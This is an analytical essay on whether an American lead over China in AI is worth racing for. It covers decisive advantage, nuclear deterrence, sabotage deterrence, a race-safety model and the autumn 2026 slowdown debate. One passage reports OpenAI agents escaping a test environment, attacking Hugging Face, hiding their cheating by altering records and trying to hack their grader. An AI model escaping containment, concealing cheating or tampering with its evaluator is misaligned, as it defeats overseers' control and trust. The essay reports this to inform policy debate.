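The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected such dominance to follow from an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reduces this step to an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does the research, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as fast. According to the critique, Bostrom never gave a measurable definition of intelligence.

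In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They write that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the argument to weapons in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligent engineers to produce a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, and robot factories to mass-produce it. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

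If military technology advanced by a century's worth of progress in a decade, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. The five-month lead at Kimi K3's release would equal only about four years. For five months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 48 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if the first superintelligence could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

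Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These answers are opinions about something nobody has yet observed.

Even with a speedup, a single advance may not be enough for one country to overpower another. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) picture AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there. Chinese developers have usually matched American models within months, and stealing the models could be even faster. On a five-level scale of computer security, only the top level protects against the most determined attacks by powerful states.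 AI companies are thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they could reach level four or five within a few months.

A country must then build the weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The armed forces then have to learn to use the result. China has the advantage in energy and manufacturing. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If the contest depended on mass production, China might win it even with the second-best model.

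Winning battles also doesn't guarantee control. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote about decisive advantage on the forum LessWrong, lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States was far stronger but still failed to get the political result it wanted. Iraq is evidence for both sides, because the United States destroyed its army with superior technology in 1991 but could not use that superiority to get the government it wanted there after 2003. A state willing to use robot police and constant surveillance might find control easier.

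### The rival's nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, concludes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani likewise said that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives.

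Nuclear deterrence depends on a country having enough weapons left after an attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to eliminate this second-strike capability. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones would disable them, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Fearon replies that such an attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. If a first strike destroyed 99 per cent of a country's 200 warheads, the remaining two could still destroy two cities. Missile defence also wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in by agents. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

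*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that nuclear weapons are simple, old technology with no network connection to hack, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's sound carries. If governments still felt threatened, they could let more officers order a launch or build systems that launch automatically. Both would protect deterrence but raise the risk of accidental war.

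One objection is that nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US Navy began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If AI made submarines trackable in 2028, a new design would come too late. But the attacker would also need years to build a worldwide tracking system, and the defender could disperse its weapons faster than it could replace them. Uncertainty favours the defender, because a leader planning to disarm a nuclear power needs to be nearly sure of success.

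### Gradual advantage

A country can gain a military advantage over a nuclear rival without being able to disarm it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the ability to subdue opponents with cyberweapons or advanced drones even though those opponents keep their nuclear deterrent.

Anthropic claims that a government could put a new model to military use within weeks. This is plausible for software that runs on equipment troops already have, but much less plausible for new equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. To do that, China would need good software and a great many drones.

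In intelligence work, AI can search satellite images and intercepted messages much faster than analysts can. It can also produce convincing decoys and false messages, so a lead helps a country conceal its own activities as well as detect those of its rivals.

The industrial advantage depends on how much AI raises growth. If one economy grows by 5 per cent a year and another by 3, the first grows about 21 per cent relative to the second in a decade. That would pay for more ships and research but not overturn the balance of power. If AI raised the leader's growth to 30 per cent, which Aschenbrenner considers plausible once robots do most work, its economy would grow tenfold relative to the other in the same period. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a commercial lead would last, because AI products have few network effects (where a product gains value as more people use it) and customers can easily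 switch.

Goldstein and Salib explain that a nuclear threat is credible only when vital interests are at stake, which is why the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If the United States fell behind in AI, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A gradual lead in AI over a nuclear power would therefore matter most in regional conflicts, and even there it would not determine the outcome.

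### What a few months' lead in hacking is worth

In July 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's representative, Chhabra, put the overall American lead over China at six to nine months and said it "really matters" for cyber operations. He thought the lead could be around 18 months without distillation, but that estimate comes from a company arguing for a policy it wants.

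A defender can use a lead to find and repair software flaws before attackers have an equally good model, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview. Suppose an organisation needs two months to find and repair its flaws and three more to get every customer to install the repairs. With a seven-month lead it finishes two months early, but with a four-month lead its customers are exposed for a month. Hospitals and power companies often take much longer to update their systems.

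An attacker can use the same months to enter a rival's networks through flaws that the rival's own tools can't find. The access can outlast the lead, because repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. A government has to choose between reporting a flaw for repair and exploiting it, because its own hackers can't use a flaw that has been repaired.

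This is a real advantage, but so far it has been more useful for spying and preparation than for winning wars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even wars involving leading cyber powers have seen few cyberattacks that had a very large effect. More capable models could change that.

### Military use of commercial AI

Most of the evidence on the United States concerns budget requests and orders, which show what the Pentagon wants but not whether its AI systems work in combat. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that the American company Palantir supplies language models to militaries worldwide. According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems. He said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

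Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, says that China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. If this is right, it shows what the Chinese military hopes to do with the models, but not that the swarms perform well. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek is working with the military, because any army can download the company's open-weight models and adapt them.

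The clearest example of AI use in combat comes from Russia and Ukraine, neither of which makes frontier models. Arbel and Tokson report that both countries deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Their experience suggests that adapting cheap AI to a weapon and producing that weapon in quantity can matter more than having the best model.

### Why a state about to be overtaken might attack

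Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang both spent years urging the United States to stay ahead of China. Yet in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect China to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument has five premises:

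1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether the rival controls it or loses control of it.
2. The threatened state can see the project coming.
3. It can disable the project at a cost it is willing to bear.
4. The rival cannot protect or hide the project.
5. Both sides know all this.

If the premises hold, neither side will try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to missiles and wider hostilities. They argue that burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. As a precedent they cite American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. This precedent only partly supports their argument, because the United States did not attack and China tested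 a bomb in 1964.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a nuclear standoff can be stable without sabotage:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is the smallest gain from victory that would make a first strike worthwhile for a state. I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, and D is the damage if it fails. With a cost of 1 and damage of 100, the gain must exceed about 12 if the chance of success is 90 per cent, but 910 if it is 10 per cent. A rival that could probably still retaliate after a first strike is therefore fairly safe from one.

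The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint. The loser cannot retaliate, and holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely, so fear of catastrophe does not deter anyone. MAIM is meant to provide the restraint by threatening the AI project instead of the attacker's cities.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects works only while those projects are easy to see and damage. Both conditions probably hold now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make projects harder to see and damage. If data centres also became secure against hackers, states could threaten them only with missiles, and a mistaken belief about what a rival was training could start a nuclear war.

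Rendall and colleagues are unsure that governments would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely. China has less reason to attack while it is a few months behind than it would if it were two years behind and falling further back. The long lead that Anthropic recommends could therefore make sabotage more tempting.

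### Two academic cases against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by granting advocates of the race four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They first object that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, the breakdown of social systems under rapid change, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical alignment work addresses only the first of these. They then question the assumptions about decisive advantage and the rival's plans.

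They summarise the effect in a table of payoffs to one country, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as revised | 3 | 1 |

Under the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, racing is better whether or not the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because of the added dangers, and the payoff of racing alone because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but under the revised payoffs racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't.

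Their case therefore also depends on one country's restraint making the other less likely to race. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, so that racing is worth 1. If American restraint would reduce the probability of China racing to r, holding back is worth 3(1 − r), which is better whenever r is below two-thirds. If American restraint would make no difference to China, the United States has no reason to hold back under these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.

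Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) with Matthew Rendall, so it is not independent confirmation. But its argument needs weaker premises: superintelligence is possible and hard to control, governments fear that it could bring dominance, and China is not already committed to a race. Dominance need not be achievable, because a false belief that it is could still cause a war.

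Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments could go to war, each expecting to win. They also worry that a weaker state would automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win first and then enforce safety rules on everyone. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China to wait without attacking, and the United States to then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that cares about making superintelligence safe.

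### The reply and the probabilities behind it

The best reply is that dominance may be possible after all. Aschenbrenner shares Anthropic's fear that AI would free rulers from relying on people to enforce their orders. A Chinese victory could then make one-party rule permanent, and much of the world might have to live under it. Even a small chance of that could justify taking serious risks to prevent it. But human extinction would also be permanent, so permanence alone does not show that those risks are worth taking.

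The disagreement turns on four probabilities:

- that a lead could bring dominance at all
- that American racing would stop China from getting there first
- that racing would cause a war or a loss of control
- that China would race even if the United States held back

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that dominance is possible, and racing cuts China's chance of achieving it first from 40 to 20 per cent. Racing then lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 4 percentage points. If racing also raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 points, it is worthwhile only if Chinese dominance would be at least 1.25 times as bad as the catastrophe. With a 60 per cent chance that dominance is possible, racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 12 points, and the threshold falls to about 0.42 times as bad. The assumed cut from 40 to 20 per cent may be too large, since faster American progress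 has so far sped up Chinese developers as well.

These probabilities also affect one another. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. The more likely it seems that superintelligence would bring dominance, the more reason China has to sabotage an American project. If both governments overestimate that likelihood, they risk war over an advantage that may not exist.

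Uncertainty about the winner also gives both sides a reason to bargain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China agree in advance that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, because the harm of losing everything far outweighs the benefit of winning everything. But the winner would have no incentive to keep the promise, so the two governments would need to set up a way to enforce it before either had superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks such agreements would collapse because breaking out of them is too easy.

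## Whether a lead buys time for safety

The fourth premise of the race argument is that a lead gives the leader time to make AI safe. A company can spend months testing a new model if its nearest rival is a year behind, but may feel it has to release the model at once if the rival is only a week behind. Critics reply that companies get ahead by hurrying and then keep hurrying to stay ahead. Theory gives some support to both sides. In practice, the American lead over China had produced little extra caution by the summer of 2026, partly because the leading American companies were racing each other.

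### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious a leader can be and still win a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

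A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). The paper gives the leader's safety level as Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. It leaves out the algebra, which is short. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It therefore compares two options:

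- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, which is worth s − Δ.

The second team does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake.

Capability and safety are measured in the same units here, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

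| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so the formula supports arguments for both a longer American lead and better relations with China. It also implies that a policy that lengthens the lead can raise enmity enough to offset the benefit. If export controls lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would be no safer than before.

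The paper assumes that every team has the same enmity, but its algebra uses only the second team's. If China is the second team, Beijing's fear of an American victory limits American caution more than Washington's fear of a Chinese victory does. An American government that wanted its own companies to be careful would therefore have reason to convince Beijing that coming second was tolerable.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. If two teams with an enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. It falls to 42 per cent if enmity is 0.5, and rises to 83 per cent with five teams at an enmity of 1. Merging teams therefore lowers the risk, and so does choosing technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time.

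Knowing how capable the teams are can also make the race more dangerous. If neither of the two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, the risk falls from 67 to 50 per cent, because neither can see that its rival is close behind. By that logic, public rankings of American and Chinese models add to the danger. But the paper acknowledges that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build trust.

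### Where the real race differs

Teams in this model get their lead by luck, without giving up any safety. The critics' argument, in its simplest form, is that a real company may have to cut more safety work to get ahead than its lead then lets it add back. With enmity at 1, an extra 0.1 of lead allows an extra 0.1 of safety, so a company that gives up more than 0.1 of safety to gain that lead ends up less safe.

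The formula also assumes that the second team weighs the risks. If that team would drop all its precautions regardless of the risk, the leader could maintain a safety level of only Δ without falling behind, however low the enmity. The only danger in the model is an accident with the winner's AI. If the model included the risk of a preventive attack, a moderate lead might be better than a very long one.

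The biggest difference is that Δ is the leader's distance from its closest rival of any nationality. When Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, it was 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and probably at least 8 points ahead of the best Chinese model. Anthropic's closest rival was therefore American, and OpenAI would still have been 5 points behind even if the United States were two years ahead of China. The national lead gives American companies time to be cautious only if they agree to slow down together.

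### How carefully developers behave

The fourth premise also depends on American developers using extra time well. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models much more likely than American ones to carry out harmful requests, but Chinese developers do not all behave alike. Moonshot, for example, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

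Moonshot thus gave up some capability for safety while it was behind, which one would not expect from a simple version of the premise. This kind of precaution suits an open-weight model, because users can easily remove a model's trained refusals but must work harder to teach it something it never learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still not harmless, since in British government tests it was about as good at attacking simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

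The most serious known safety lapse of 2026 happened at an American company, OpenAI. In July, more than 1,200 of its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026) reports that the agents divided up the work on a message board and altered records to hide their cheating. Amodei says they also tried to hack the program grading them, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

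The best Chinese model was then three to five months behind, depending on the measure, so a lead of that size did not ensure that OpenAI could contain its own agents. This doesn't prove that competition caused the failure, since a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

Known incidents are a poor way to rank the two countries on safety, because they depend on what companies disclose. Several of the American failures are public because the companies reported them or let outsiders investigate. A developer that did not disclose its accidents would look safer than it was.

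### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

A public argument about slowing AI development began in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon said the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing mass extinction this decade at more than 10 per cent.

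Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's statement. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but was more capable could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

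Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies can keep training models but should take long enough to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. Industry-wide limits on the pace of progress would need the government's help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

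Two of Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with him within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and that Musk also endorsed the essay. Altman told *Fortune* that it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public with so much happening in AI safety. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind and Meta made no public comment that weekend.

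Trump first rejected the idea in remarks to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, replied that Amodei and Altman could control AI's pace without new regulation.

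Either man could slow down his own company, but if only one did, the other would take the lead, and Chinese developers would still have a rapidly improving American model to learn from. This is why Amodei asked for coordination.

Other Republicans were closer to Trump than to Amodei. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable for what they build, but said it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi reports both remarks, and also that Amodei admitted to CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

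Beijing reacted mainly to the parts of the essay about China. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that any company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it continued at full speed.

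Some American critics were just as suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead on 19 November. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties.

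Leavy criticized the plan from the opposite side. He sees two ways to win the race, publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and he thinks the plan threatens both. A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so requiring that someone always be able to pull a model back would rule out American open-weight releases. China already leads in open models, and Leavy expects such a rule to extend its lead. This is a real drawback, although the same rule would stop the most dangerous American models from spreading beyond anyone's control.

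In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) partly answered Karpf by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The government could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The White House had already recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators in an Accord on Super Intelligence.

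The second essay also addresses the main objection to the fourth premise. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in them. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by being ahead Anthropic draws others into racing towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that an example set from second place would have some influence, but less.

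The second essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, on 6 December, Amodei said that he would support a pause if it included China. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei considered a partial slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would introduce controls at home and restrict China's access to technology, while Beijing would limit its own AI because it could threaten the Communist Party.

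### How much time the lead could pay for

If American companies stopped improving their models, the lead would last as long as the forward-looking gap. If the best Chinese model was 8 points behind in November 2026 and Chinese developers gained 16 points a year, they would catch up in six months.

A slowdown could buy more time than a complete stop. Suppose American progress fell from 23 points a year to 12 while China kept gaining 16. The gap would shrink by 4 points a year and disappear after two years. American models would gain 24 points in that time, which would have taken about a year at the old pace, so the slowdown would buy almost a year. It might buy more, because Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy.

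Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are necessary. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled how AI might speed up its own development. It estimated how much a waiting period would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
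|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Delaying only a pretraining run by six weeks would gain just two or three days, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime.

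The 14-day wait would use up little of the United States' lead. The longer period could use up much of it if Chinese developers kept their pace, though they would probably slow down somewhat too. American companies and the US government could therefore take the first steps without China. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes stricter controls would bring is too short, and the United States would need China's agreement.

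### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

In Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028, China is one to two years behind and has reason to negotiate over safety. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal that slows both countries.

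Both views can be right under the values from the race model. Suppose each country values its own success at 1, the other's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. An unrestricted race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and an agreement cuts this to 5 per cent. An agreement that fixed China in second place would be worth about 0.48 to China (0.95 × 0.5), while one that gave each country an equal chance of being first would be worth about 0.71 to each (0.95 × 0.75).

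| | China has a 40% chance of winning the race | China has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing to China | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Would China accept second place (0.48)? | No | Yes |
| Value of racing to the United States | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Would the United States accept equal terms (0.71)? | Yes | No |

A longer lead makes China more willing to accept a poor deal, as Anthropic expects, but it also makes the United States less willing to offer a fair one. With these numbers, the two countries can reach a deal in either case, but only if each recognises its own strength. If Washington thinks China has a 10 per cent chance of winning while Beijing thinks it has 40 per cent, each will reject the terms the other would accept. Such a disagreement is a real danger because Beijing may expect its own chip industry to close the gap in the 2030s.

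The history of nuclear arms control offers some support to the critics. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But it is hard to separate the effect of the American lead from that of broader relations, because the Cold War was just beginning in 1946 and relations were improving by 1972.

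The 2026 talks don't settle the question either. The September agreement on an AI incident channel came when Chinese models were unusually close behind American ones, but the two governments were also negotiating over trade, so the narrow gap may have had little influence on the agreement.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China's commerce ministry gave a hint in its response to Amodei, when it treated a company executive's essay as evidence of what the United States wanted. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for a new Cold War. Goldstein and Salib's approach gives export controls a clearer role in negotiations than Amodei's plan to keep them in place, because Beijing has no reason to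 make concessions if Washington will never ease the controls.

Lifland would start by pausing American AI research, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would be a good answer to Ma's suspicion that American companies only want others to slow down, because they would be giving something up themselves. It would also shrink the lead while the talks went on. With a forward-looking gap of six months, a two-month pause would use up about a third of it, so Washington would have to set a deadline.

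### What a verified slowdown would need

The two governments would first have to choose a limit that inspectors can check. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei puts more weight on blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. A cap is easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and measure how heavily a data centre uses them. Deciding whether a model is safe enough takes judgement, and American and Chinese officials would have good reason to disagree.

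They would also have to find hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026. If it were as energy-efficient as Huawei's Horinger data centre, it would draw about 21 megawatts. That is an eighth of what Horinger uses, and little enough for the site to pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, so they might miss it if they relied on satellite images alone. Records of chip production and sales would help, but they would not include smuggled chips.

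Any fixed limit on compute would also weaken over time. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then a year later the same hidden site could train an equally capable model in about seven weeks. The governments would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Limits on research would be much harder to verify, because small experiments need few chips.

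Some rules would need inspectors inside the companies. A waiting period, for example, limits what a company does with a model on its own computers, which nobody can see from outside. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. For an agreement with China, similar evaluators would have to work inside Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and both governments would have to trust them. Each side would fear that evaluators might steal its methods. To reduce that risk, they could report only whether a company had kept to the limits. This would also keep each side from learning exactly how close the other was, which can be dangerous according to the race model.

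Inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, so inspectors would have to monitor it almost continuously rather than visit every six months. The agreement would also need penalties, for the reason Karpf gives about banks. The simplest penalty would be for the other side to resume development. This threat is stronger if the two countries are nearly level when the agreement begins, because a country two years behind could not quickly catch up with a rival that cheated. The United States could also offer to ease its chip controls in stages as China complied, and tighten them again if it broke the agreement.

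Models that are already public would remain a problem. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep improving it, whatever Washington and Beijing agree to. A freeze on training larger models would limit these improvements, but it would not remove the cyber capabilities people already have on their own computers.

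## Whether the leading country's politics spreads with its AI

Some evidence supports the race argument's fifth premise, that American leadership is better for liberal democracy than Chinese leadership. Chinese police have used AI to suppress protest, autocrats turn to Chinese surveillance systems when they face unrest, and Chinese models avoid subjects that Beijing censors. But most of this requires only adequate AI, so an American lead would prevent less of it than the argument assumes.

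Anthropic describes three ways China could harm freedom if it led in AI. Powerful AI could let rulers stop relying on human enforcers, who can refuse orders or change sides. China could also sell its systems to other autocrats, which would help them stifle dissent. Finally, Anthropic expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for everyone else. A related worry is that people around the world will get their information from models that follow Beijing's censorship rules.

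### Repression with fewer people

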